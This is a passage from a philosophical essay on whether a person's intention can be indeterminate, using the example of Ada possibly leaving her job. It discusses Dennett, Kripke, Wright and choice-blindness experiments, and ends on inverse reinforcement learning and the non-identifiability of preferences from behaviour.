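Ada's brother and flatmate are in the same position. Each treats as noise something that the other treats as evidence. The brother thinks she intends to leave and is being slow about it. He puts the permit down to habit and thinks the interview was for a dull job. The flatmate thinks Ada intends to stay and likes to know what she is worth, and discounts what she told her friend because people say that sort of thing after a bad week.

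Over the next year, they agree about most of what she will do and are usually right, though sometimes both are wrong, as when she misses the summer party. They disagree four times. The brother correctly predicts that she will go to a recruiter's open evening and ask a former manager for a reference. The flatmate correctly predicts that she will volunteer for a project that runs into next year and sign up for a training course whose fees she must repay if she resigns. The brother says she took the course because it flattered her, and the flatmate says she asked for the reference as a precaution.

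Dennett thinks that two interpreters could each keep winning some of their disagreements indefinitely, and that the list of wins might not help either of them improve. In that case, he says, there are two real patterns in the agent's behaviour and no deeper fact that makes one of them the agent's real state of mind. The observer can choose between them on practical grounds.

He accepts that some interpretations become absurd when we defend them, as when someone insists that a woman didn't know a gun was loaded because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. If Ada hands in her notice and the flatmate says Ada mistook the letter for a holiday request, the flatmate's interpretation has become absurd too.

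Dennett considers the objection that a close look at the moment just before someone acts would favour the interpreter who predicted the act. He grants that the evidence favours that interpreter at the end, but says that this brief advantage doesn't refute the other interpretation any more than the wrong prediction itself does. This reply works better for a person's general outlook than for an intention. When Ada is walking to the personnel office with a signed letter, she intends to resign, and the flatmate should agree. But it may remain open whether she already intended to resign in the autumn.

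### Can the rivals stay level?

Dennett gives reasons to think that serious ties are rare. In a note to *True Believers*, he borrows a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy. A short message in code may have several quite different solutions, but the longer the message, the less likely two unrelated solutions are to both work. Dennett similarly argues that we could say a simple thermostat has beliefs about the temperature of a room, but the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If a thermostat can also see people shivering, knows that Winnipeg is cold in December and shops around for fuel, very few other interpretations will fit. In 1981 he wrote that, for human beings, the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations is "practically negligible". Ten years later he called it a genuine and stable possibility, which is compatible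 with its being very rare.

David Lewis was more confident. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked what would follow about Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Among other conditions, he required that the attributions give Karl reasons for what he does and that Karl's beliefs be able to show in his behaviour. Lewis accepted some mild indeterminacy, like that of "gavagai". But he thought that if two radically different interpretations met all his conditions, this would only show that we had not yet found all the conditions. No example could refute that position, so it is more a research policy than an argument.

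Simple statistics also suggests that most ties would eventually break. Suppose the brother wins 55% of his disagreements with the flatmate in the long run. After 20 disagreements, the flatmate could easily be ahead by luck. By the usual statistical standard, it would take about 400 to show that the brother's lead was not chance, and nobody's career contains 400 tests of whether she intends to leave one particular job. So a level score after a few years shows very little, and often it will be a case of underdetermination. The question is indeterminate only if the two interpretations would also stay level over everything Ada would have done in other circumstances.

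A tie can also arise without such a fine balance. The brother might be better at predicting whom Ada talks to, while the flatmate is better at predicting what she signs. More evidence wouldn't put either ahead overall, because there is no single correct way to weigh one kind of success against the other. But they could then pool their results. "Ada keeps in touch with other employers but commits herself to this one" predicts better than either original interpretation and isn't much longer.

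Dennett excludes this by supposing that the wins follow no pattern. Even so, by comparing notes, the brother and flatmate can learn that each is right about half the time when they disagree, so both have been too confident in those cases. A third person who copied them where they agree and gave even odds where they don't would do no worse than either of them and would have a more accurate idea of the odds. Where the odds are even, the natural description is that Ada has no settled intention either way. She may still be deciding, or hers may be a borderline case of intending to leave. So a lasting tie gives us some reason to drop both original attributions, which Dennett doesn't consider when he says that the choice between them is up to the observer.

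### Stances and facts

Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, attack Dennett's rules for interpreting a creature. Dennett tells interpreters to attribute the beliefs that the creature *ought* to have, most of which will be true. He seems to support this with the evolutionary argument that a capacity for belief would have no survival value if it didn't mostly produce true beliefs. Fodor and Lepore answer that a creature's evolutionary history is a matter of fact. If that history guarantees that the creature's beliefs are mostly true, then this is also a matter of fact and doesn't depend on interpretation.

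Perhaps, then, most beliefs are true by definition. Fodor and Lepore imagine "shmeliefs", which do everything that beliefs do, but whose definition doesn't require most of them to be true. If we had only shmeliefs, we would still have states of mind with definite contents. They also find it mysterious how taking a stance could create facts. We can tell children that Father Erosion wants to wash away the soil and that the Tree Fairy wants to stop him, but the story doesn't affect whether forests have the function of preventing erosion.

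Dennett can accept much of this. He can treat rationality as a starting assumption that interpreters revise when it leads to bad predictions, and give up the claim that it is true by definition. That would suit intention, since people sometimes have intentions that clash. Dennett had also already said that we choose whether to adopt the stance, but not whether it succeeds. But Fodor and Lepore are right that requiring interpreters to assume rationality doesn't show that any attribution is indeterminate. To show that, Dennett needs cases in which different interpretations are tied for best.

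Fodor also thinks that such cases would have a hidden answer, in sentences written in a language of thought in the brain. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, allows that inner writing might sometimes help. In one example, a man scribbles "GRAND LEGS—SEIZE OURS!", and we discover from his brain that he was writing in French, about a large legacy and sixteen bears. But Dennett also recalls umpiring a baseball game in which he jerked his thumb to signal "out" while shouting "safe". When the players asked which he had meant, he couldn't say. If a brain scan had found both intentions written in the appropriate places, we could say it was a definite fact about him that he had two conflicting intentions, but this wouldn't settle which call he meant to make.

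A representation in the brain may also leave things out. When a bar that is red at the top and green at the bottom crosses their blind spot, people see a complete bar but can't say where the colours meet. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) suggests that the brain may conclude only that the bar is red above and green below, without placing the boundary anywhere. There would then be no fact about where the person sees the boundary, just as there is no fact about whether Falstaff had a sister. Dennett accepts that only experiments can show whether this happens. A stored plan to leave could likewise contain nothing about a transfer to the sister company.

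In *Real Patterns*, Dennett uses a second set of frames to explain why people's beliefs and intentions nevertheless seem so definite. He started with black dots spread around five centres, thinning out gradually on either side. He then repeatedly placed a narrow slit, three dots high, at random on the frame, and gave all the dots inside it the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars appeared where there had been none before. He thinks words have a similar effect. A customer who orders some baked beans doesn't have a number in mind, and would be surprised if the waiter asked how many. Similarly, if someone asks Ada whether she is leaving, "yes" and "no" may both be more definite than her state of mind.

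### What evolution designed

Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, thinks Dennett should have started from design. Suppose we can see one corner of a piece of paper, and the marks on it look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We have no reason to expect the rest of the paper to match the rest of Stockholm unless we think somebody drew it as a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions give us no reason to expect more unless something has designed the creature to act sensibly. In living things, natural selection and the kinds of learning it has produced do this designing. Millikan concludes that the content of a mental state depends on what selection or learning shaped it to do. That history can be quite definite even if we are unable to discover it.

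She accepts that some indeterminacy remains. When a frog's eye detects a passing fly, it may be vague whether the signal is about a fly, food or a certain protein. Someone looking through a stereoscope sees one object, although each eye is looking at a different picture, and it is unclear which pictured object the person sees. But she thinks these problems are local and don't spread from one belief to all the others, as they would if every belief got its content from its place in a network. She also doesn't think that a realist must find a definite belief in every confused person. A realist can say that some states have no definite content, as long as it is definite which ones they are.

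Another of her examples is a problem for any theory based on prediction. William wants to impress people, but he always tries to do so by belittling their achievements, so he reliably offends them. We can confidently predict the offence, yet he doesn't intend it. Dennett's best answer is to test the attribution more widely. If William intended to offend people, he would be pleased when he succeeded and would try something else when he failed. The same test applies to Ada, who may keep both options open without planning to.

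Dennett denies that history settles what a thing is for. People now use old flat irons as bookends, and the irons work better for that than for pressing clothes. A robot's purposes may gradually depart from what its designers intended. In his 1990 paper, he concludes that neither "What is it for?" nor "What does it mean?" needs to have one right answer. The example of the iron doesn't really show this, because it is definite both that the iron was made for pressing clothes and that its present owner uses it to hold up books. Millikan says something similar about biological traits that change function, since selection now maintains them for the new function.

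Millikan's theory might imply that the function of a plan is to guide later conduct. But Ada's state of mind on Sunday evenings guides a little of her conduct and then fades. It could be a plan that isn't working properly or something less than a plan, and her evolutionary history seems unlikely to settle which. Millikan's theory allows for this kind of local indeterminacy, and her objection is stronger against the idea that all of Ada's beliefs and intentions are open to reinterpretation at once.

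### Are patterns real enough?

Other critics think that calling beliefs and intentions "patterns" doesn't make them real. Engel discusses John Haugeland's worry about what exactly is real in a pattern. The dots in Dennett's frames are trivially real, but if the bars are real only because people see them, they are no more real than a man's profile in a cloud. Engel thinks Dennett can answer this, because by Dennett's test a pattern is there if a shorter description of the data exists, even if nobody ever finds that description.

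Engel himself objects that Dennett never properly explains how the patterns in people's behaviour relate to physical processes in their brains. If the two match up systematically, there ought to be laws connecting them, and Dennett's view starts to look like the stronger theories he wants to avoid. If they don't, it is hard to see why attributing beliefs predicts anything. Engel also thinks it is too easy for Dennett to declare that these patterns have causal powers.

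Dennett's evidence that beliefs have causal powers is that changing what people believe changes what they do. A "Free Lunch" sign in English will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning matters much more than the colour of the lettering. This is good evidence that beliefs make a difference, but it doesn't explain how they do, so Engel's complaint stands. Even an explanation might not settle Ada's case. Suppose neuroscientists discovered exactly why she feels resolved on Sundays and has forgotten by Tuesday. Unless they also found something that clearly worked as a plan, they would have explained why her brother and her flatmate were each right half the time, but the two could still disagree about what she intends.

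## The agent's own word

Ada's brother and flatmate could ask her whether she intends to leave her job. They need evidence to work this out, but Ada doesn't seem to need any. If she knows that she intends to leave, then there is a fact about it, because nobody can know something that isn't true. If the evidence supported her brother's and flatmate's interpretations equally well, that would show only that they know less than she does. This is the strongest objection to the idea that an intention can be indeterminate.

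The objection relies on first-person authority. An *avowal* is a person's sincere statement of their own present intention or other mental state, such as "I have a headache" or "I'm going to resign". Crispin Wright (2000), in *Self-Knowledge*, sets out what a theory of avowals has to explain. People don't base avowals on evidence, others normally accept them, and people normally know when they are in the state in question. It would be absurd, for example, to say "I don't know whether my feet are sore". But according to Hossein Khani, in *Intention, Judgement-Dependence and Self-Deception*, Wright thinks avowals of hopes and other attitudes carry less authority than avowals of pain.

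### Knowledge without observation

A follower of Descartes would say that Ada has this authority because only she can observe her own mind. Anscombe thought that observation was the wrong model, at least for what people do on purpose. In a thesis on Anscombe's account, Xu finds three claims in *Intention*: someone who is intentionally doing something knows that she is doing it, she knows this without observation, and her knowledge is practical. Ada, for example, doesn't need to watch herself type up her CV to know that she is applying for jobs.

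Anscombe explained "practical" with a story about a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective has written "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the detective's list is wrong. If the man's own list says "butter", the mistake is in what he bought, not in the list. An expression of intention is like the shopper's list. So if Ada says "I'm leaving in June" and is still there in July, she may have been right about her state of mind and then failed to do what she intended, or changed her mind.

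Philosophers disagree about how much of this is right. The chapter *Practical Knowledge* argues that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. Davidson's example was a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and doubts that the tenth is coming through. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally. Others have tried to explain Anscombe's claim by treating an intention as a kind of belief about what one will do, a view that *How We Know What We're Doing* rejects. Neither dispute weakens Ada's authority much. The man with the carbon paper knows what he is trying to do, even though he is unsure whether he is succeeding.

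Anscombe's account weakens the objection in another way. If Ada's avowal doesn't report something she has observed, her authority gives us no reason to think that there is always a definite intention to observe. She can know what she intends whenever she has made up her mind, but on some Wednesdays there may be no definite intention for her to know.

### Searle's objection to Quine

John Searle used first-person knowledge to argue against Quine in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987). Quine had concluded from behaviourist assumptions that no fact decides whether his translator should write "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Searle asks us to apply this to ourselves. When I say "rabbit", I know that I mean a rabbit and not a part of one. If Quine's assumptions imply that there is no difference between meaning one and meaning the other, they must be false. Searle therefore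 accepts Quine's reasoning as valid, but treats it as a refutation of behaviourism.

Quine's defenders can answer that "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbit" is true whatever the speaker means. Someone whose word "rabbit" stood for undetached rabbit parts could say the same sentence with the same confidence, and would also be right. Searle would say that he is relying on his understanding of the difference between rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, which he has whether or not he puts it into words. This seems a good reply to a strict behaviourist, because it is strange to leave what someone understands out of a list of all the facts that could bear on what they mean.

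But Searle chose a case in which the speaker has no doubts. Ada on a Wednesday is more like the umpire who signalled "out" while shouting "safe". He also had first-person access to his own mind, but he couldn't say which call he had meant.

Ada can sensibly say "I honestly don't know whether I'm going", though it would be absurd for her to say that she doesn't know whether her feet are sore. This counts against the view that she must know she intends to leave if she does, and must know she doesn't if she doesn't. On that view, since she either intends to leave or doesn't, she would always know which, and could tell her friend. Anyone who believes in borderline intentions has to say either that people don't always know what they intend, or that it can be borderline whether they know.

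### "I was going to say"

People are also confident about intentions they never carried out. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (§§633–660), Wittgenstein considers a speaker who breaks off mid-sentence and, when asked later, usually still knows what he was going to say. This need not mean that the whole thought was already there and that he now reads it off from memory. William Child discusses these passages in *Remembering intentions* (2010). They are directly relevant to Ada, who may have to say in December what she intended in October.

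Wittgenstein denies that the thought must already have been complete. The speaker remembers a few details, perhaps that he had drawn a breath or had just thought of a counterexample, but "not even all of them together shew your intention" (§635). Wittgenstein compares the memory to a snapshot that shows only a hand, a hat and a bit of a face, yet we seem to know for certain what the whole picture showed.

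Wittgenstein argues against the idea that a speaker who reports a past intention is remembering a single inner experience that was the intention. When we try to recall such an experience precisely, it seems to vanish, and we find only thoughts, feelings, movements and connections with earlier situations (§645). Even if we found a sensation, such as a particular tickle, that accompanied every intention a person has, we would still need a reason to call it the intention (§646). We can't equate the intention with inner speech either, because someone who had said to himself "Now I'll deceive him" might not have meant it seriously (§641).

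The speaker also doesn't work out his earlier intention by interpreting the details, since he doesn't consider or weigh them (§637). Wittgenstein calls the speaker's statement a "response", which tells the listener something about the speaker beyond what happened at the time (§659).

This leaves two ways to understand Ada if she says in December, "I was going to leave, you know." Either she had the intention in October and remembers it without relying on evidence, or her saying so now helps to settle what we can truly say about October. Wittgenstein doesn't choose between them. The first is surely right if she had decided on the train and was about to hand in her notice. The second has some appeal if she was only half inclined to go, but it has an awkward result. If a better offer arrives, she will probably say that she always meant to leave, and if her firm promotes her, that she was never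 serious. She could be equally sincere either way, and what happened in October would be the same. So either at least one of the two statements would have to be wrong, or her state of mind in October was indefinite enough to allow both.

### The pupil and the quus numbers

A better defence of the agent's authority might start with as clear an intention as possible. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (§185), a teacher has taught a pupil to write number series and tested him on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher tells him to continue adding 2 past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil says that he went on in the same way. He seems to have taken "add 2" to mean adding 2 until he reaches 1000, then 4 until he reaches 2000, then 6 for the next thousand, with the step growing by 2 each time.

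The teacher will say that she meant him to write 1002. She did, but she probably wasn't thinking of 1002 when she gave the order, and she can't have been thinking of every later step. Wittgenstein suggests that "I already knew he should write 1002" means something like "If someone had asked me, I would have said 1002" (§187). He compares this to saying that one would have dived in to rescue somebody who had fallen into the water. The same account helps explain Ada's intention to leave. The teacher's order covered 1002 because she would have given that answer without hesitation, but if someone had asked Ada whether a transfer to the sister company across the river would count as leaving, she might have answered either way.

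Saul Kripke turned the pupil's mistake into a much more general argument in his book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic tells you that if you want to use "plus" as you always have, you should say 5, because you have always meant *quus*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the definition, with ⊕ for quus:

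- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise

Every sum you have done so far fits both plus and quus. Either way, 12 + 10 is 22 and 56 + 56 is 112. 68 + 57 is the first sum you have met for which they give different answers. Kripke agrees that the sceptic's suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But he says that if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and he asks what that fact is.

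The sceptic doesn't restrict the search to behaviour. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, he lets you have a perfect memory and access to every fact about your mind that could matter. Searle's complaint against Quine therefore doesn't apply to Kripke, who lets the first person in and still can't find the fact. He goes through about ten candidates:

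- **An instruction you gave yourself.** Perhaps you learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But then the sceptic asks whether by "count" you meant count or *quount*, which gives a different result for large heaps.
- **What you are disposed to answer.** You would say 125, but you would also die or lose the thread before adding very large numbers, so your dispositions don't distinguish plus from a rule that changes beyond your reach. People also make systematic mistakes. If someone regularly says that 6 + 5 is 10 and 6 + 6 is 11, we want to say that he means plus and gets it wrong. A theory that reads his meaning off his answers can't say this.
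- **An inner experience.** You might have a special feeling whenever you mean plus. But a feeling, like a headache, doesn't tell you whether to answer 125 or 5.
- **A basic state of meaning plus, which nothing else explains.** Kripke admits that this answer may be irrefutable, but calls it desperate. It leaves mysterious how a state of a finite mind could cover endlessly many sums, and how you would know that you were in it.

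Some philosophers accept the last answer and don't find it desperate. John McDowell rejects the assumption that whatever is in a person's mind must be interpreted before it can fit some actions and not others. Alexander Miller argued in 2024 that it can be a basic fact about a man that his intention concerns addition and not quaddition. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". On his reading, Wittgenstein escapes it by giving up the search for such a fact about the individual and allowing us to say that someone means plus if her answers agree with ours in enough cases.

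Kripke's argument also applies to intentions, because they too fit some outcomes and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to see Sartre's play *No Exit* on Wednesday. Going to the theatre fulfils the intention and staying home to mark exams doesn't, and the sceptic can ask what makes that so. If the argument works, it applies equally to a woman who has signed her resignation letter, so it can't explain what is special about Ada. It does show that even if Ada could inspect everything in her mind, she would still need to say how any of it made one outcome the one she intended.

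### Wright's reply

Wright thinks Kripke's sceptic is asking people to look for the wrong thing. On his view, Ada doesn't find out what she intends by discovering some other fact about herself, because her own judgement helps to make it true that she intends it. As Hossein Khani sets out the account, it begins with a case in which Ada understands what leaving and intending are, is attending to the question and isn't deceiving herself. In that case, she intends to leave if and only if she judges that she intends to.

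This match could have two explanations. A thermometer's reading matches the temperature because the thermometer detects it, while a prison sentence matches what the judge announces because the announcement sets it. Wright thinks judgements about one's own intentions are more like the judge's announcement. He requires that we can know of the match just by reflecting on the concept of intention, and that we can describe the good conditions without presupposing what Ada intends. The conditions also can't amount to "whatever it takes for her to be right", which would make the match trivial. Finally, there must be no better explanation of the match than that her judgements help to settle the facts.

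If this is right, a person knows that she meant plus without having to find a feeling or an instruction that rules out quus. Some critics object that this account starts a regress. The judgement "I meant plus" has its own content, and something has to make it a judgement about plus and not quus. If that takes a further judgement, the same question comes up again. Wright takes judgement as basic, so he doesn't try to build content out of something that has none. That is a legitimate place to stop, but it leaves the account better at explaining why we should take people's word about their intentions than at explaining how thoughts come to be about anything.

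For Ada, this means her word isn't just one clue among several. Suppose she thinks the matter over calmly and concludes that she does intend to leave. Her friend can't reply that the parking permit counts equally against it, as the flatmate might. But Wright also thinks that intentions resemble dispositions, because they have to fit what a person says and does in situations that haven't come up yet. Someone who intends to prosecute every trespasser has committed himself to an unlimited number of responses. If he lets the first two trespassers go, his judgement about what he intends starts to look mistaken.

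### Undecided or self-deceived

When Ada is attending to the question and is plainly undecided, Wright's account implies fairly clearly that she doesn't intend to leave, because she doesn't judge that she does. On Wednesday, when she is busy with a spreadsheet, the account doesn't settle the matter, because she isn't attending to the question. We could ask what she would judge if someone raised it, but perhaps she would sincerely say yes to her friend over a drink and no to her manager in a meeting. Her judgements then can't determine whether she has the intention on Wednesday, so Wright's account allows the sort of indeterminacy that the appeal to her authority was meant to exclude.

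Asking her may also prompt a decision. Wittgenstein notes that a person who says he is going away tomorrow may be telling someone that his holiday ends then, holding to his intention after hearing arguments against it, or making the decision at the end of a quarrel ("All right! Then I leave to-morrow!") (§588). If Ada says "Yes, I'm going" in the third way, her friend learns what she intends from now on, but very little about the weeks before.

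People sometimes try to find out what they want rather than simply deciding. In *Can Wittgenstein's Philosophy account for Uncertainty in Introspection?*, Hubacher Haerle notes that Wittgenstein's interpreters usually attribute such uncertainty to indecision or self-deception. He objects that neither explains how much thinking people do to resolve it. Wittgenstein's example is a man who asks himself whether he really loves a woman or is only pretending to himself (§587). The man calls up memories and imagines how he would feel in different situations. Ada could do the same by imagining her last day at the office. She would be using some of the same evidence as her friend, but she can also tell how the imagined scene makes her feel. This may settle the question or leave her as unsure as her friend.

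Self-deception is a harder problem for Wright. He mentions people who can't bring to mind the intentions they are acting on, and weak-minded people who persuade themselves that they have formed an admirable but difficult intention when they haven't. If Ada announces every spring that she is leaving and never applies for anything, she may be in the second group. But "not self-deceived" comes close to meaning "not wrong about what she intends", which would make Wright's claim trivial. He answers that we are entitled to presume that people aren't deceiving themselves until we have definite evidence that they are.

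That evidence will come from what Ada does and how other people interpret it. So when her behaviour conflicts badly enough with what she says, she loses her authority, and her brother and flatmate are left with the question they started with. Hossein Khani thinks Wright needn't have worried about self-deception, because isolated cases are local failures that a general account of intention can ignore. That may be a fair defence of Wright's theory, but it doesn't help Ada's friend, who wants to know about one person and may be looking at one of the local failures.

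Annalisa Coliva's account would preserve more of Ada's authority. She distinguishes commitments, which people form by judging and for which they are answerable, from dispositions, which may pull the other way. A self-deceived person can be right about her commitment and still fail to live up to it. On this view, Ada might be committed to leaving while her habits keep her at her desk, but then it should be fair to criticise her for not going. If she has only ever felt sure on Sunday evenings, and has never treated the matter as closed, it is doubtful that she has committed herself to anything.

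### Choice blindness

Psychologists have tested how well people keep track of their own choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the person to explain the choice. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

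The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter had fumbled it, which left 354 switched trials. Participants caught 46 of the switches at the time, or 13%. They had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. Unlimited time helped a little, but even with that and a less similar pair of faces, people caught no more than 27% at the time. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, described the trick, and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed something pick out the suspect photographs. Counting these late detections, participants caught at most 26% of the switches. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% thought they would have noticed if someone had switched the faces.

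Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between the reasons people gave for their real choices and the reasons they gave for supposedly choosing faces they had rejected. Some people cited a feature that only the switched face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. Others cited a feature that only the original face had, such as a smile, while holding the picture of a solemn woman.

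Three smaller computer experiments had already supported the same conclusion. Participants detected 19% of switches between abstract patterns, 32% between women's faces and 37% between men's faces. In the last experiment, eye-tracking confirmed that participants had looked at the pictures both before and after choosing.

Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, later repeated the experiment with jam and tea. Shoppers chose between two samples. The researchers then secretly swapped the contents of the containers and asked the shoppers to taste or smell their choice again and explain it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of all the swaps. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or between the smells of mango and Pernod, they missed at least half. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applies the method to investments and pensions,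 and reports that in earlier studies many people missed the changes even when researchers accounted for attention and engagement.

These results count against the view that people can look inward and report why they did something. At least some participants made up a reason, and it felt to them like an ordinary explanation. The results also suggest caution about remembered intentions, since people accepted within seconds that they had chosen a face they had turned down. Participants may have forgotten their choice or never thought to check, and Johansson and colleagues draw no conclusion about the mechanism. The researchers add that most participants would have spotted the switches if the task had been to look for them.

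But the experiments don't show that there was no fact about what people intended. They depend on there being one, because the experimenter has to know which face the person chose in order to hand over the other. They also don't show that people were wrong about what they were doing as they did it. Someone pointing at the face on the left knew that she was pointing at it, which is the kind of knowledge Anscombe had in mind. Her reason for preferring it may have been indefinite, and she might have had no particular reason until somebody asked for one.

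Choosing a face takes a couple of seconds and has no consequences, while leaving a job takes months of planning, so Ada would presumably notice if someone handed her a contract for a job she had declined. But if she tells her friend that she turned down the interview because the job sounded dull, she may have thought of that reason only as she spoke, even if she is sincere. Her friend has better reason to believe her when she says, after thinking it over, that she is going to leave her job.

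## Why many goals fit the same behaviour

A mouse can't tell us what it intends, so we have to infer its goals from its behaviour. Suppose a researcher puts a mouse at the foot of a T-shaped maze several hundred times, with cheese at the end of one arm, and it goes to the cheese in 80% of trials. Other goals fit this record besides the one most people would assume, which is that the mouse wants the cheese and sometimes takes a wrong turn. Some of these other goals would still fit even if the researcher knew exactly what the mouse would do in every possible maze.

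### Working back from behaviour to utility

A *policy* specifies what a system does, or how likely it is to do it, in every situation. At the junction, the mouse's policy is to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. A *utility function*, which computer scientists usually call a reward function, assigns each outcome a number showing how strongly a goal favours it, perhaps 1 for the cheese and 0 for the empty arm. Reinforcement learning is a way to search for a policy that scores well on a given utility function. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards, from a policy to a utility function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised this problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

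In their version, the agent is perfectly rational and the researcher knows how the maze works. A utility function then fits the policy if the agent could never do better by taking a different action once and going back to the policy afterwards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition like this, for every action *a*:

(P<sub>π</sub> − P<sub>a</sub>)(I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R ≥ 0

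R lists the utility of each place in the maze. P<sub>π</sub> and P<sub>a</sub> give the chances of moving from each place to each other place, under the policy and under action *a*, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later utility counts than earlier utility. The expression (I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R is the total discounted utility the agent can expect from each place onwards.

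Suppose that every place has a utility of 1 and γ is 0.9. Whatever the mouse does, its total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. No action is better than any other, so the left-hand side is always 0 and the condition holds for every policy. A mouse that doesn't care where it ends up might do anything, including going to the cheese. Amin and Singh add that testing the mouse in more mazes won't rule out a constant utility function, because it fits the mouse's behaviour there too.

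Ng and Russell suggested choosing the utility function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the constant function, but the researcher is then choosing among the candidates by a rule that was not learned from the mouse.

Perfect rationality is an awkward assumption for this mouse anyway. A perfectly rational mouse with even a slight preference for cheese would go to it every time, so the 20% of wrong turns would mean that it has no preference. Many researchers therefore assume *noisy* rationality, on which an agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For an 80–20 split, this gives:

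β × (utility of cheese − utility of the empty arm) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

Here β measures how reliably the mouse acts on its preferences. If β is 1, the cheese is better by 1.39, and if β is 10, it is better by only 0.139. If β is −1, the cheese is worse by 1.39, and the mouse tends to choose what it likes less. Researchers normally exclude this last case by assuming β is positive.

### A clumsy mouse, a perverse mouse and a creature of habit

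Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without such assumptions. They use the term *planner* for whatever turns a utility function into a policy, including all of the agent's biases and mistakes. An account of the mouse consists of a utility function and a planner, and it fits if together they produce the mouse's policy.

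Suppose a mouse choosing between two arms of a maze picks the one with cheese 80% of the time. At least three accounts fit this behaviour. The mouse may like cheese and have a planner that picks the better arm 80% of the time. It may dislike cheese and have a planner that picks the worse arm 80% of the time. Or it may have no preferences and a planner that would produce the same behaviour whatever its utility function was. Since that last planner ignores utility, we can pair it with any utility function. So every possible utility function fits every possible policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann prove in one line.

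They also describe an agent that likes each of its actions for its own sake. Their proofs are for policies without randomness, but they note that the same setting covers pseudo-random behaviour. We can therefore imagine the mouse following a fixed list that sends it away from the cheese on one trial in five. On this account, the mouse wants to go to the cheese on most trials, wants to avoid it on the others, and never makes a mistake.

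The perverse mouse and the clumsy mouse do the same thing in every possible maze. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so no further test of behaviour could separate the two. The perverse mouse may seem as far-fetched as Kripke's "quus", but quus differs from plus in its answer for 68 + 57.

The difference still matters to anyone who wants to help the mouse, because extra cheese would please the clumsy mouse and distress the perverse one. A helper's loss is how far it falls short of the best it could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, some utility function that fits the agent's behaviour makes this loss at least half of the greatest possible loss.

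### Why the simplest account doesn't win

We might expect simplicity to favour the clumsy mouse. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it, which is known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has an account that fits can get the policy from it by applying the planner to the utility function. This takes very little extra code, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
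2. The creature-of-habit account needs only the policy, an instruction to ignore utility, and a utility of zero for everything.
3. So that account is about as short as any account can be.

The account of the mouse as perverse is nearly as simple as the account of it as clumsy, because we can turn either into the other by adding two minus signs, one to the planner and one to the utility function. We therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether the mouse likes or dislikes cheese.

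Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a person's behaviour is much longer than the shortest one, because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible account has to say how much of each offer came from this bias and how much from liking the item, while a program that only reproduces the offers doesn't. The conjecture is plausible for people but less so for the mouse, since "likes cheese and goes wrong one time in five" is hardly longer than a description of what the mouse does.

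The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that in a specially designed language, the sensible account could be a single character. They restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as adding a minus sign take little code. A few extra lines hardly matter when the program describes a whole human policy, but they could easily decide which account of one mouse in a T-shaped maze is shortest, so simplicity is not a reliable way to choose between accounts of the mouse.

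The habit explanation also differs less from the goal explanation than it seems to. To cover every possible maze, a habit needs either an enormous list of responses or a short program that works out what to do. The shortest such program might well locate the cheese, find a route to it and add some errors. If so, the habit already contains something very like the goal of getting cheese.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people can interpret one another only because they share *normative assumptions* about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Davidson's principle of charity is one of them. An interpreter who assumes the mouse is mostly rational will reject the perverse interpretation at once. Without such an assumption, we could attribute any strange desire to an agent by also attributing a strange way of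 acting on it, much as Quine's second translator could always defend "rabbit part".

### Adding beliefs

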